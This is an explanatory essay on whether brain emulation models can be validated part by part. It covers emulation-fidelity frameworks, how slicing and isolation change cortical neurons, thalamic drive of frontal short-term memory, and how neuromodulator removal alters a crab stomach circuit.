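# Whether brain emulation fidelity can be validated component by component

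## What does it mean to validate one part of a brain emulation?

A brain emulation is a computer model that reproduces what a brain does by reproducing its internal workings, down to some chosen level of detail. Nobody has yet emulated the brain of a mouse or a human. Many neuroscience models cover only a piece of the brain, such as a single nerve cell, a small circuit or a patch of cortex. Anyone who hopes to assemble an emulation from such pieces needs to know whether each one is right, preferably before joining them. But a piece of brain doesn't normally work alone. Cut off from the rest, it may behave so differently that testing it alone gives poor evidence of how it behaves in the brain. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) lists among the field's open questions whether researchers can isolate the brain from the body, or even single regions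 such as the cortex or the cerebellum.

A neuron is a cell that receives signals from other cells, combines them, and sends its own signals down a long fibre called an axon. Most of these signals are spikes, electrical pulses that last about a millisecond. An axon usually meets another neuron at a synapse, a junction where a spike releases a chemical that makes the receiving neuron more or less likely to spike. A circuit is a group of neurons linked by synapses into a working unit. Neuromodulators, such as dopamine and the neuropeptides, are chemicals that change how neurons and synapses respond, often over a wide area. A connectome is a map of a nervous system's neurons and the synapses between them.

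The roundworm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, a fruit fly about 130,000, a mouse about 70 million and a human about 86 billion. The number of inputs to each neuron also matters when isolating one part of a brain. Haspel, Baker and colleagues (2023) point out in *The time is ripe to reverse engineer an entire nervous system* that a single neuron in a rodent's cortex receives input from thousands of others, a number of the same order as all the connections in the worm's nervous system.

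### Emulation, simulation and two kinds of checking

The word "emulation" comes from computing, where one program can imitate another machine by reproducing its low-level operations. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, a roadmap whose definitions later authors still use, contrast it with simulation. A simulation matches a system's outward results. An emulation also matches the internal causal dynamics that produce them. In symbols, let a system have a state *x*, a rule *f* that updates the state given the inputs *I*, and a rule *g* that turns the state into an output *O*:

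x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)), O(t) = g(x(t))

One system simulates another if, given the same inputs and nearly the same starting state, it produces the same output within some tolerance. It emulates the other only if the two have the same update rule, allowing for a one-to-one relabelling of the states.

Sandberg and Bostrom admit this is too strict for brains. Even three connected neurons can behave chaotically, so that two copies starting in almost the same state soon drift apart. They suggest that the model's error need only stay below the brain's own noise, so that an observer could not tell the model's behaviour from something the original might have done. In practice a tester compares statistics over many runs, since even a perfect copy would not match every spike.

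Zanichelli and colleagues illustrate the difference between simulation and emulation with a language model trained on somebody's diary. The model may imitate the writer's style well, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it will most likely make one up. An emulation of the writer's brain would recall the memory or report that there was none. Agreement on familiar cases is weak evidence of a shared mechanism, because differences in mechanism show up when conditions change. Conditions change in this way when a circuit model that passed its tests in a dish is placed inside a model brain.

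Checking a model involves both verification and validation. *Rigorous Neural Network Simulations* (Trensch, Gutzen and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes the system of interest, the mathematical model that describes it, and the program that runs the mathematics. Verification checks whether the program carries out the mathematics correctly. Validation compares the program's results with the system of interest. When Trensch and colleagues moved a published network of 1,000 model neurons onto SpiNNaker, a computer system limited to fixed-point arithmetic, small numerical deviations in single neurons affected the activity of the whole network. A comparison with real tissue means little until such errors are removed, because they can be mistaken for features of the biology.

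In the companion paper *Reproducible Neural Network Simulations*, Gutzen, von Papen and colleagues (2018) ask modellers to state which system they are modelling and the boundaries within which the model should hold. Validation takes more than one test, and it measures how well the model agrees with the system only within those boundaries, so using the model more widely requires further tests. If a modeller adjusts a parameter until the output matches a recording, that match is not evidence that the model is right, so a fair test needs a second set of data.

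The dispute over validating components is largely about the requirement to specify which system is being modeled. Someone modeling a cortical circuit might mean the circuit as it behaves in a dish or in an animal, and a good test for one may be nearly useless for the other.

### What the 2008 roadmap assumed about parts

Sandberg and Bostrom wrote their roadmap after a workshop in Oxford in 2007. They ranked possible achievements on a ladder of success criteria:

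| Level | Name | What it takes |
|---|---|---|
| 1a | Parts list | An inventory of all objects at a given size scale, with their properties and interactions |
| 1b | Complete scan | A three-dimensional scan of a brain at high resolution |
| 2 | Brain database | Scan and parts list combined, so that each object in the brain has its entry |
| 3 | Functional brain emulation | The running model shows a substantial range of the species' basic activity, such as slow-wave sleep or wakefulness |
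| 4 | Species generic emulation | The full range of behaviour and learning typical of the species |
| 5 | Individual brain emulation | Activity more like that of one particular brain than of any other |
| 6a–6c | Social role-fit, mind and personal identity emulation | The emulation can fill a social role, has the same kind of subjective states, or continues the original person |

Levels 1a to 2 are collections of data rather than emulations. The authors mostly set aside the three versions of level 6, which they consider poorly understood and hard to test.

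This ladder does not include models of parts, which the roadmap lists separately as a milestone called "partial emulation". The term means a complete emulation of one neural system from the scan of a particular brain, such as the retina, a ganglion (a cluster of neurons) from an invertebrate, or a circuit from V1, the first visual area of the cortex. Sandberg and Bostrom already thought in 2008 that much-studied systems such as cortical columns and the hippocampus might prove very hard to emulate, because nobody had characterised their inputs, outputs and function well enough. They considered the retina promising because it is accessible, fairly simple and fairly well understood. From there they proposed moving up the visual pathway to the lateral geniculate nucleus, a relay station in the thalamus, and then to the visual cortex, since each stage would have relatively well-defined inputs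 from the stage before.

Three of the roadmap's working assumptions favour testing by parts. Non-organicism holds that emulating a brain requires understanding only its component parts and their functional interactions, not the brain as a whole. Component tractability holds that researchers can understand the parts at the lowest level of the model well enough to simulate them accurately. Scale separation holds that somewhere between atoms and the whole brain there is a level below which the details stop mattering individually. Computers have this property, so a software emulator can track bits and ignore currents. Turbulent fluids lack it, so forecasting the large eddies requires tracking the small ones. Sandberg and Bostrom concede that emulation would be infeasible if brains were like turbulence in this respect.

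They also proposed using small neural systems to determine how much detail an emulation needs. Researchers would emulate these systems at different resolutions and compare the computationally relevant behaviour of each emulation with that of the real subsystem. A match would show that the chosen level of detail suffices for that subsystem.

Somebody could accept all three of these assumptions, build a brain from well-understood neurons, and still hold that a region of it cannot be tested alone. Scale separation would allow a modeller to replace the molecules inside a synapse with a simple rule, but not to separate a circuit from neighbouring circuits built at the same scale. Non-organicism includes the interactions between parts as well as the parts themselves. Testing by parts also requires that parts at the same scale be separable from one another, which the roadmap does not list among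 its assumptions.

Sandberg and Bostrom's chapter on validation is short. They describe neuroscience as being in an early "debugging" phase, in which researchers test data by replication or when something unexpected turns up. They suggest building a "gold standard" model at the highest possible resolution and simplifying it until noticeable errors appear. They also suggest running reconstruction software on artificial brain tissue whose true wiring is known. Both proposals would catch mistakes in how a model is made, but they don't establish what conditions a real circuit should be in when someone compares it with its copy.

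### How much a model must match

Seventeen years later Zanichelli and colleagues introduced a threshold, the "minimal brain emulation", to mark off emulations from simulations. On the report's website, *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, they give the requirements as a list. The model must

- cover approximately all the neurons of the brain
- follow an accurate connectome at the level of synapses
- include a diversity of cell types
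- use at least point neurons, which treat each cell as a single electrical unit without internal geography
- run at the timescale of spikes

The report's threshold for a "whole brain" model is 90 percent of the neurons, while the website's is 95 percent of the neurons across 95 percent of the volume. A model of one component, such as a retina or a slice of cortex, cannot meet either threshold, however good it is. It can still be an emulation of that component in Sandberg and Bostrom's sense of reproducing its inner dynamics.

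A model can pass the threshold without being accurate. Zanichelli and colleagues treat faithfulness separately, as a measure of how well the model's predictions match a biological reference. A complete model of a fly brain with badly chosen synaptic strengths could meet every item on the list and still predict the fly's activity poorly.

*Functional Tests Guide Complex “Fidelity“ Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation* (Linssen and Koene, 2025) defines fidelity as how closely the characteristics of an emulation match those of the person whose brain was scanned to make it. Since there is no simple way to compare two systems with so many variables, the paper proposes a battery of tests at two levels. The lower-level tests measure network activity: how often neurons fire, how the intervals between spikes are distributed, how strongly neurons correlate, whether particular spike patterns recur, how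 far the cells synchronise, and how the network responds to stimuli. At the upper level, the emulated person would take cognitive and behavioural tests, such as finding a way through a maze, remembering a sequence of letters, naming the ink colour of a word that spells a different colour, or recalling personal memories. The tests are meant to measure correspondence rather than ability, so the emulation of somebody with dyslexia should have dyslexia.

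Researchers have not agreed on a standard battery of tests or on what score would be good enough. Linssen and Koene regard even a comprehensive battery as necessary but not sufficient for validation. Researchers also cannot in general decode what spikes mean, so they may not be able to tell whether a mismatch in spike statistics, such as a correlation, is harmless or serious.

Validating a single component is harder still, because most of the upper level is missing. A slice of cortex has no memories to recall and cannot walk a maze. A tester has only the statistics of its activity and its responses to stimulation, with no behaviour to show which discrepancies matter. Some components, such as the retina, are partial exceptions because they have a recognisable job. A tester can check whether a model retina sends the brain the same signals as a real one about the same image. It is much less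 clear what the equivalent test would be for a patch of association cortex.

### One slice of cortex, three kinds of fidelity

Suppose a laboratory keeps a slice of rat cortex alive in artificial cerebrospinal fluid and records from its neurons, and a modelling group then builds a model of the same tissue. Someone who calls the model faithful could mean any of three things.

The first is fidelity in isolation, which means that the model responds as the real tissue does when both are cut off from the rest of the brain and given the same test. The experimenter injects a current into a cell or stimulates a bundle of fibres, the modellers simulate the same input, and the responses match. For a fair comparison, the modellers have to make the same cuts in their model. Slices of brain tissue are typically 300 to 400 micrometres thick, and according to *Unveiling the Synaptic Function and Structure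 Using Paired Recordings*, slicing can remove up to 90 percent of the axons of some pyramidal cells, the main excitatory neurons of the cortex.

An emulated patch has fidelity in place if it matches the original patch as it was in the living rat, under the inputs and chemical states present there. Evidence for this is much harder to get. Haspel and colleagues point out that researchers cannot record all the inputs to even one neuron in a mouse, let alone to a patch of several thousand. Trensch and colleagues similarly argue that, for network models in general, recordings of single cells sample so little of the activity that modellers can often check only for consistency.

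The joined model, which runs the patch together with models of everything else, has system fidelity if it matches the rat's brain activity and behaviour.

Adding neuromodulators to Sandberg and Bostrom's notation shows how the first two are related. The circuit's update rule becomes *f(I, m, x)*, where *m* stands for the neuromodulators present. A test in the dish compares the model's rule with the real one over the few values of *I* and *m* that occur there, while fidelity in place requires agreement over the values that occur in the animal. If the two ranges hardly overlap, a model can match the circuit in the dish but not in the animal, unless it contains the correct mechanisms and these still hold in the animal.

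The electrical resistance of a neuron's membrane shows both possibilities. *Cellular and Network Contributions to Excitability of Layer 5 Neocortical Pyramidal Neurons* describes how low background activity in slices makes this resistance higher than in the living brain, so a neuron sums its inputs over a longer time and a greater distance along its branches. A model that copies the slice's resistance as a fixed number will be accurate in the slice but wrong in the animal. A model that contains the channels and synapses that determine the resistance might pass the same test in the slice, but its resistance should also fall without adjustment when it receives realistic background activity.

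Isbister, Ecker and colleagues (2026) went through both stages in *Modeling and simulation of neocortical micro- and mesocircuitry*. Their model of part of the rat's somatosensory cortex, which handles touch, has 4.2 million neurons. They used slice recordings both to set the properties of the neurons and synapses and to check them. Then they replaced the missing excitatory input from other regions with artificial noise and compared the network's activity with data from living animals. They made it a rule not to readjust synapses afterwards to improve the network's activity, reasoning that a connection valid for single cells should make an equally valid contribution to a population. Gutzen and colleagues take the opposite view, that networks of validated parts still need validation as networks.

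A good result for the whole model also doesn't guarantee that its parts are correct. Haspel and colleagues note that many different neuronal properties can produce the same behaviour, which makes it essentially impossible to infer the interactions between neurons from behaviour. A joined model might behave correctly because an error in one region cancels an error in another. This matters for the argument that follows, which treats joining the parts as the solution.

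### The argument against testing by parts

The case for early integration, which means joining the component models before anyone has shown each one to be faithful, goes as follows.

1. What a circuit does depends on the inputs that reach it, the neuromodulators around it and the activity of the brain as a whole.
2. Isolating the circuit removes these influences.
3. A model of a circuit can be validated only under conditions in which the circuit behaves as it does in the brain.
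4. Nothing short of the rest of the brain, or a working model of it, is an adequate substitute for what isolation removes.
5. So modellers must join the parts early, and validate them as parts of a whole.

The first two premises are matters of degree, and both have good support for cortical tissue. The protocol paper *Standardized protocol for plasticity assessment in the aging mouse neocortex* acknowledges that slicing severs long-range connections within the cortex and from the thalamus, so the tissue loses its normal input patterns. In the hippocampus, slicing also cuts the fibres from the nuclei that supply neuromodulators, although *Tonic activin signaling shapes cellular and synaptic properties of CA1 neurons* describes the local connections as well preserved. The second premise is weaker for a retina, because its main input is light and an experimenter can still show it pictures. The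 fourth premise is an empirical claim about substitutes such as the noise that Isbister and colleagues used.

The third premise is a claim about what validation is, and it is contestable. Trensch and colleagues define validation relative to a system of interest, an intended use and certain prescribed conditions. Under that definition, a modeller can choose the slice itself as the system of interest and test whether the model slice matches the real one under the same conditions. Modellers already do this. *A realistic morpho-anatomical connection strategy for modelling full-scale point-neuron microcircuits* takes a slice 500 micrometres thick from a model of CA1, a region of the hippocampus, stimulates it from the side where input normally arrives, and compares the result with published experiments on real slices. *Credibility, Replicability, and Reproducibility in Simulation for Biomedicine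 and Clinical Applications*, a guide to good practice, advises modellers to keep slice conditions and living-brain conditions separate when validating the same model, which presupposes that each can provide a test.

A test on a brain slice also has some bearing on the intact brain, because the ion channels and synapses in the slice are largely those that were working in the animal. If a model gets their behaviour wrong in a dish, where the experimenter controls almost everything, there is little reason to trust it in the intact brain, where nobody has that control. Slicing injures the tissue, so a model that fails the test may still be a good model of healthy cells. Even so, a clear failure in isolation is usually a reason to repair that part of the emulation.

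A defender of the third premise can reply that passing a test in the dish is much weaker evidence than failing one, because some mechanisms are inactive there. A model that leaves out dopamine receptors may perfectly match a slice that contains no dopamine, then go wrong as soon as the joined brain releases some. This reply seems correct, but it supports only the narrower premise that fidelity in isolation does not establish fidelity in place. This means that tests in the dish need to be supplemented with others. How many others depends on coverage, the share of the conditions a part meets in the intact brain that its tests have sampled.

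Even if all four premises are granted, the argument overlooks that a researcher might also test the model of a part against that part inside a living animal. Haspel and colleagues propose something close to this for *C. elegans*. They want to stimulate and record neurons throughout the worm's intact nervous system, work out how each neuron's output depends on its inputs, and build the simulation from these results. *Whole-brain, bottom-up neuroscience*, an essay in The Transmitter, supports the same programme and favours a small animal because researchers cannot divide a living brain into parts and scan them in parallel. Both works argue for studying whole nervous systems, but they still use the single neuron as their unit of measurement.

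Concern for welfare is a separate reason to build and test isolated parts before attempting an integrated brain. If a whole-brain emulation could suffer, the early ones would be a particular worry, because their builders would not know what errors they contained. Linssen and Koene note that there is no agreement about the moral status of an emulated person or about which mental capacities would confer it. They also suggest that low-fidelity emulations could be prone to mental disorders, including new ones not found in nature. Mistakes seem much safer in a few thousand simulated neurons with no body and no behaviour, though nobody can say how much safer. But if the argument for early integration is sound, builders could not take this precaution. They would have to join parts of unknown quality, and perhaps create something that can suffer, to find out whether the parts were any good.

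## Which inputs does a circuit lose when it is cut out of the brain?

Most synapses on a cortical neuron carry signals from outside any piece of tissue small enough to keep in a dish. In the primary visual cortex of the cat, neurons that respond to edges of the same orientation form columns about 200 micrometres across. Anatomists estimate that 92 percent of the excitatory synapses near the middle of such a column come from neurons outside it. For ocular dominance columns, which are about 800 micrometres across and contain neurons that respond mainly to one eye, the estimate is still 76 percent. Sixteen times the area therefore only triples the share of synapses that come from inside the column, from 8 to 24 percent.

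The anatomists estimated the local share of these synapses from three-dimensional reconstructions of single neurons, because it is hard to tell in a piece of tissue whether a synapse was made by a neighbour or a distant cell. The shape of a cell's axon shows where the cell could make synapses, so they added up the contributions of neighbouring cells and attributed the remaining synapses to cells further away. This is an inference from a sample of cells in one area of one species, but *Spatial continuity of neurons explains non-random network architecture*, which models how the shapes of neurons determine wiring, also treats most connections in the brain as long-range.

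Slicing also removes many local connections. A cortical slice 0.5 millimetres thick has four to five times as much connectivity between pyramidal cells and other neurons as one 0.4 millimetres thick.

Paré, Shink and colleagues (1998), in *Impact of Spontaneous Synaptic Activity on the Resting Properties*, estimate that a pyramidal cell receives about 10,000 inputs, some 70 percent of them from other cortical neurons, near or far. They note that pyramidal cells in waking animals fire about ten times a second. If all the inputs fired at that rate, each cell would receive 100,000 spikes every second. Many of those spikes would release no transmitter, but the rest would still bombard the cell constantly. This bombardment largely stops when the cell is in a slice.

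### What the missing bombardment does to a neuron

A neuron keeps a voltage across its membrane, negative on the inside, and fires a spike when that voltage rises past a threshold. An active synapse opens channels in the membrane, and each open channel acts as a small leak. The ease with which current crosses the membrane is its conductance, *G*. If the cell is treated as a single electrical compartment, then

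G = g(leak) + g(exc) + g(inh)

R = 1/G, τ = C/G

V = [g(leak)·E(leak) + g(exc)·E(exc) + g(inh)·E(inh)] / G

The three *g* terms are the conductances of the resting membrane, the excitatory synapses and the inhibitory synapses, and each *E* is the voltage towards which that conductance pulls the cell's voltage. *R* is the input resistance, which determines how much a given current changes the voltage. *C* is the membrane's capacity to store charge. The time constant *τ* measures how long the effect of an input takes to fade, and *V* is the average voltage.

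Cutting the incoming axons brings the two synaptic conductances close to zero. The average voltage falls because little excitation remains to raise it. Cells in Paré and colleagues' slices rested at around −80 millivolts, whereas a database of more than 1,000 neurons from intact cat cortex gives an average of −62. The voltage also fluctuated less, with a standard deviation 10 to 17 times smaller in the slices than in the living brain and close to the noise of the recording equipment. With fewer channels open, the input resistance rises and the time constant lengthens, so each input moves the voltage further and its effect fades more slowly.

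A weak input can be less likely to make a cell spike in a slice than in the intact brain. In a slice, the cell rests far below its spike threshold, so an input too weak to close the gap never triggers a spike. In the intact brain, synaptic bombardment keeps the cell's voltage fluctuating nearer the threshold, so the same input sometimes succeeds. As input strength increases, the chance of a spike therefore rises gradually in the intact brain, but almost in a single step in the slice. Neurophysiologists call the bombarded condition the high-conductance state. Models of this state also predict that a neuron resolves the timing of its inputs more finely and that a synapse's position on the cell matters less.

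Slices and living brains differ in many ways, so comparing them cannot show that lost input causes the differences between their cells. Paré and colleagues therefore recorded from cells in anaesthetised cats while bathing the surrounding cortex in tetrodotoxin, a poison that blocks spikes and so stops the synaptic transmission they trigger. Input resistance rose by about 30 to 70 percent, close to the values in slices. In slices, the poison changed input resistance by only about 4 percent, as expected if there was little activity left to block.

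The rise of 30 to 70 percent was measured from a relatively quiet moment. During intense activity, resistance fell by as much as 70 percent from that same baseline. Together, these figures imply that a silenced cell can have four to six times the resistance of a very busy one. *Impact of network activity on the integrative properties of neocortical pyramidal neurons* (1999), which compares cells before and after tetrodotoxin, gives a ratio of about five.

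These cats were anaesthetised because long, stable recordings from inside single cells were not possible in awake cats. *Noise Enhancement of Neural Information Processing* reports that the first recordings from inside cortical neurons in awake animals also showed depolarised cells under intense, irregular synaptic bombardment.

A later experiment in mice suggests a different cause. *Differences in the Electrophysiological Properties of Mouse Somatosensory Layer 2/3 Neurons* confirms that pyramidal cells have a lower resistance and a shorter time constant in the living brain than in slices. But neither value changed substantially when the experimenters applied tetrodotoxin, so they attribute the gap mostly to properties of the cells themselves rather than to the bombardment. They suggest that the species, the cortical region or the absence of long bursts of intense activity in their awake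 mice might explain why their results differ from those in cats. They took their measurements within ten minutes of applying the toxin, so slower chemical influences may not have had time to fade.

If the mouse result holds for a given cell, realistic input alone will not correct the resistance of a model built from slice recordings, because the cell itself differs between the slice and the animal.

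### Synapses release more in a dish

The bath around a slice also alters its remaining synapses. Release probability is the chance that a spike arriving at a synapse releases transmitter. A synapse with a high release probability uses up much of its available transmitter on the first spike of a series, so its later responses shrink. In the living brain, the size of a response depends relatively little on the synapse's recent activity. Borst (2010), in *The low synaptic release probability in vivo*, took this as a sign that release probability is much lower in the living brain than in slices.

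Borst lists several possible causes, including the maturity of the tissue, higher background activity in the living brain, steady inhibition by transmitter already present in the fluid, and a lower concentration of calcium outside the cells. Calcium has a strong effect because its entry into the axon's ending triggers release. *Vesicular release probability sets the strength of individual Schaffer collateral synapses* reports that raising the calcium concentration from 1 to 4 millimolar at single synapses in the hippocampus raised release probability from 0.26 to 0.87. The dependence can be steeper at lower concentrations. *Calcium-Sensing Receptor* cites a widely observed rule that release varies with the fourth power of calcium. Under this rule, losing a third of the calcium cuts release by about 80 percent, because (2/3)⁴ is about 0.2.

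Paré and colleagues kept their slices in a bath containing 2 millimolar calcium. The simulations in *Cortical reliability amid noise and chaos* suggest that a difference in calcium concentration could change how a whole network behaves. In that model of a small volume of cortex, calcium strengthens excitatory synapses more than inhibitory ones. At 1.25 millimolar the network reproduces several features of activity in living animals, but just above that concentration it switches abruptly from irregular firing to synchronised bursts. Somebody who measured neurotransmitter release in a calcium-rich bath and copied the values into a model of the living brain might therefore get the wrong kind of activity, even if every measurement was accurate.

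Experimenters can change the composition of the bath, though they can't reconnect severed axons. Slices of ferret visual cortex in a fluid more like the brain's own have produced a slow, sleep-like rhythm without any outside input. Ordinary slices are therefore silent partly because of the fluid around them.

### Isolating a slab of living cortex

A brain slice loses its inputs, its normal fluid and most of its neighbouring tissue at once. To separate these losses, physiologists cut slabs of cortex free inside 29 living, anaesthetised cats, where the tissue stayed in place and at body temperature. Each slab was about 10 millimetres long, 6 wide and 4 to 5 deep. Under the anaesthetic, intact cortex shows the slow oscillation, a rhythm typical of deep sleep in which neurons over a wide area switch together between activity and silence a little less than once a second.

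The slow oscillation continued in the cortex beside the slab but was absent inside it. Neurons in the slabs were silent for up to a minute at a time, and then many of them became active together for between half a second and three seconds. Six of the slabs had no spontaneous bursts, but an electrical pulse could set off a burst in 27 of the 29.

Single neurons also changed. They rested at about −70 millivolts instead of −62 and had more than twice the usual input resistance, as expected from the loss of synaptic bombardment. Cells that fire in rapid bursts made up 39 percent of the neurons in the slabs, compared with 15 to 20 percent in intact cortex under anaesthesia and fewer than 5 percent in naturally waking and sleeping cats. A small steady current was enough to make a bursting neuron fire single, regular spikes, so cutting the tissue had not replaced one type of cell with another. A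 model built by counting cell types in the slab would therefore include too many bursting cells, unless it also reproduced this switch.

In six more cats, the physiologists isolated a whole gyrus, a ridge of the folded cortex, measuring about 30 by 20 millimetres. It produced a rhythm close in frequency to the normal slow oscillation. It lacked only spindles, which are brief runs of faster waves. Spindles depend on the thalamus, a deep brain structure with connections to and from most of the cortex.

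The explanation that the physiologists proposed for this effect of size begins with the tiny amounts of transmitter that synapses release at random, without any spike. Occasionally enough of these coincide in one neuron to make it fire, and the activity spreads through its neighbours. If each of *N* neurons has a small chance *p* of starting a burst in a given moment, the chance that at least one of them does is

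1 − (1 − p)^N

so larger pieces of cortex burst more often. Using rates of random release measured in the slabs, the calculation gives an average gap of 24 seconds between bursts for a slab of about 10 million neurons, and 4.9 seconds for a gyrus of about 100 million. Ten times as many neurons shorten the gap only fivefold, because random release falls off after each burst and takes time to recover.

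Size alone does not determine the rhythm, since those ferret slices were far smaller than any slab. When the physiologists doubled the strength of the random inputs in a simulated small network, it burst about once every two seconds, like a much larger piece of cortex. Changing the fluid to one that makes neurons more excitable could have a similar effect.

The time since the cut also affects how to read these experiments. Early work found the slow oscillation unchanged in cats whose thalamus had been destroyed, while later work found it greatly reduced. *The Slow Oscillation in Cortical and Thalamic Networks* attributes the disagreement to timing, because the early recordings began two days after the damage, while the later ones ran continuously from before it. The rhythm was slower for up to 12 hours and returned to about its normal frequency within 30 hours. In isolated slabs, too, the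 slow oscillation nearly recovered, but faster activity did not. A circuit adapts to isolation, so a model that matches it on the first day may not match it on the third.

Cutting out a circuit also injures the tissue, which may partly explain differences between isolated and intact tissue. In *Age dependency of trauma-induced neocortical epileptogenesis*, experimenters cut the white matter beneath a region of cortex in cats. Within a few hours, slow waves had fully or partly recovered in 30 percent of the animals, while the other 70 percent developed discharges of the kind seen in epilepsy.

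In a hemispherotomy, an operation for severe epilepsy, surgeons disconnect most of one hemisphere and leave it in the skull with its blood supply. *Hemispherotomy leads to persistent sleep-like slow waves in the isolated cortex* reports strong slow waves in the disconnected side while the patient is awake. The other hemisphere also lost its connections across the midline, but it kept its inputs from below the cortex, and its activity did not slow significantly. Losing the inputs from below the cortex therefore seems to matter more here than losing those from the opposite hemisphere, even though a very large number of connections link the hemispheres.

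### Silencing the thalamus during a planned movement

Short-term memory is a harder case than slow waves, which are fairly simple for cortex to produce. In short-term memory, neurons keep firing for a second or more after the stimulus has gone. Many models explain this by reverberation, in which neurons in a local circuit keep the activity going by exciting one another. If that were a complete explanation, a patch of frontal cortex would be a good candidate for testing alone.

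Guo, Inagaki and colleagues (2017), in *Maintenance of persistent activity in a frontal thalamocortical loop*, tested this in mice. A mouse felt a pole with its whiskers, waited a little over a second, and then licked left or right depending on where the pole had been. During the wait, neurons in the anterior lateral motor cortex (ALM), a frontal region, fired in a way that predicted the lick. So did neurons in the parts of the thalamus that send signals to ALM and receive signals from it.

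The experimenters used mice whose inhibitory neurons respond to light, and shone light into the thalamus during the wait. Activity fell to 2 percent of normal in the thalamus and to 6 percent in ALM, where 309 of 314 recorded neurons fired less. Recordings from inside the ALM cells showed that they had mainly lost excitation rather than gained inhibition. Activity in ALM dropped about 5 milliseconds after activity in the thalamus. A route through the neighbouring primary motor cortex would have taken more than 14 milliseconds, so the thalamus must have been driving ALM directly.

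Guo and colleagues also silenced two cortical regions that send axons to ALM, and compared the effects on the voltage of its neurons.

| Region silenced | Neurons projecting to ALM among those silenced (at least) | Change in ALM voltage |
|---|---|---|
| Thalamus | 16,558 | −18.7 mV |
| Primary motor cortex, same side | 26,599 | −3.3 mV |
| ALM, opposite side | 38,062 | −1.4 mV |

The region with the most projecting neurons had the least effect, which is a reason for caution about the synapse counts from cat visual cortex. Isolating a column cuts off the 92 percent of its excitatory synapses that come from outside, but this figure doesn't indicate which of them the circuit needs. A few thousand axons from one source may matter more than a much larger number from another.

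The thalamus also depends on ALM, and when Guo and colleagues silenced ALM, activity in the connected thalamus fell to 25 percent of normal. The thalamus does more than supply the cortex with general excitation. When they inhibited the thalamus with light twenty times weaker, average firing in ALM fell only slightly and some neurons fired more, but the difference between "left" and "right" trials shrank. The memory therefore seems to depend on a loop through both structures. The method could not determine exactly which thalamic nuclei take part, and the measurements of near-total collapse cover only about the first tenth of a second, before activity partly rebounded.

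*Spatiotemporal constraints on optogenetic inactivation in cortical circuits* concludes more broadly that neurons in both sensory and motor cortex cannot maintain activity without drive from the thalamus, and adds that they may also need input from other cortical neurons. The isolated gyrus did oscillate by itself, but it was producing a sleep-like rhythm in an anaesthetised cat, whereas the mice were awake and holding a plan. Cortex can evidently produce that rhythm without the thalamus but cannot hold a plan, at least straight after the loss.

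### Different behaviour does not make a model untestable

For cortex, these results support the first two premises of the argument for early integration, that a circuit depends on its inputs and that it loses them when isolated. They do not by themselves show that testing a model of the isolated circuit is useless.

A model of the cat slabs could be checked against measurable properties, such as the time between bursts and the speed at which activity spread. The physiologists tuned their model neurons to recordings from slabs. They had to estimate several quantities roughly, and they acknowledge that other explanations may fit the same data, but they found that the same mechanism also accounted for the faster, more regular rhythm of larger pieces of cortex.

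Isolating a circuit can even expose an error that comparison with recordings from the intact brain would not reveal. Suppose a modeller builds ALM as a self-contained circuit that maintains a plan by local reverberation. Its activity during the wait might closely match recordings from a normal mouse, even though the mechanism is wrong. Removing the input from the thalamus would reveal the error, because the model keeps firing while the real cortex goes nearly silent.

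A model of ALM that correctly falls silent without thalamic input could still be wrong about how the cortex uses that input when it is present. Playing a recorded thalamic signal into the model would test this only in open loop. In the mouse the loop is closed, so the thalamus's signal depends on what the cortex sent it a few milliseconds earlier. In a closed loop, a small error in the model's output would change its next input, but a recording stays the same whatever the model does.

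## How much do neuromodulators change what a circuit does?

Cutting a circuit out of the brain removes most of its neuromodulators, and these can change what the circuit does even when its wiring and other inputs stay the same. Most modulators bind to receptors on a neuron's surface that start chemical reactions inside the cell. These reactions change how readily certain ion channels open, how much transmitter a synapse releases, or how strongly the receiving neuron responds. A few modulators open channels directly.

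A simplified neuron shows how one wiring diagram can have several input-output functions. Suppose its firing rate *r* depends on its input *I* and on the modulators present, *m*:

r = k(m) · [I − θ(m)], or zero if I is below θ(m)

Here *θ* is the threshold and *k* is the gain, the increase in firing rate for each extra unit of input. If the gain is 1 and the threshold is 10, an input of 8 has no effect. If a modulator lowers the threshold to 5, the same input makes the neuron fire at a rate of 3, and an existing synapse begins to pass on signals. A second modulator that doubled the gain would raise the rate to 6, though the connection would look the same anatomically in all three cases.

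### A crab's stomach rhythm without its modulators

The stomatogastric ganglion controls the stomach muscles of crabs and lobsters. In the crab *Cancer borealis* it has 26 neurons. Some of them produce the pyloric rhythm, a firing pattern that repeats about once per second and probably helps filter food. A pacemaker cell and the two PD neurons coupled to it fire first. They inhibit the other neurons in the circuit, which then fire in a fixed order as the inhibition wears off.

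Physiologists can keep this nervous system working in a dish for days, with the ganglia that supply its modulators still attached. The modulatory axons all arrive through a single nerve, so an experimenter can cut or block it and leave the circuit's own wiring intact. Hamood, Haddad and colleagues (2015), in *Quantitative Reevaluation of the Effects of Short- and Long-Term Removal*, did this in 115 crab preparations. Within 30 minutes the average rhythm had slowed from 1.20 to 0.52 cycles per second. Every preparation slowed, but only nine stopped. Earlier papers had given the impression that the rhythm usually stops, because an excitatory modulator's effects are easiest to see in a slow or silent preparation, and published figures tended to show those preparations.

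The loss of modulators also affected the timing within each cycle. With the nerve intact, the point in the cycle at which a neuron started or stopped firing depended weakly or not at all on the speed of the rhythm, but without it the two were strongly correlated (about 0.82). Someone who studied only the isolated ganglion might therefore build this dependence into a model as a basic property of the circuit.

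The ganglion changes further if it goes without modulators for days. In the spiny lobster, the rhythm stops when experimenters cut the nerve, then returns after three or four days in culture. *Long-Term Neuromodulatory Regulation of a Motor Pattern–Generating Network* (Thoby-Brisson and Simmers, 2002) reports that by then the synapses between the neurons have weakened by up to 50 percent, the membrane currents have changed, and the cells can oscillate on their own. *Transition to Endogenous Bursting After Long-Term Decentralization Requires De Novo Transcription* (Thoby-Brisson and Simmers, 2000) found that the recovery depends on new gene transcription during a critical period. Mizrahi, Dickinson and colleagues, in *Long-term maintenance of channel distribution in a central pattern generator neuron*, measured a 43.4 percent rise in one potassium conductance of the PD neurons.

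Researchers disagree on whether the crab's rhythm recovers. *Episodic bouts of activity accompany recovery of rhythmic output* (2003) describes bursts of rhythmic activity that begin several hours after the loss of input, followed by a stable rhythm after one to four days. Hamood and colleagues recorded continuously from 19 preparations for six days and found no recovery. Even in the fastest five hours of each recording, the rhythm was similar to what it had been half an hour after the cut. They also found that changing the fluid in the dish could speed up the rhythm, in one example for several hours. Someone who checked only occasionally might mistake this for recovery.

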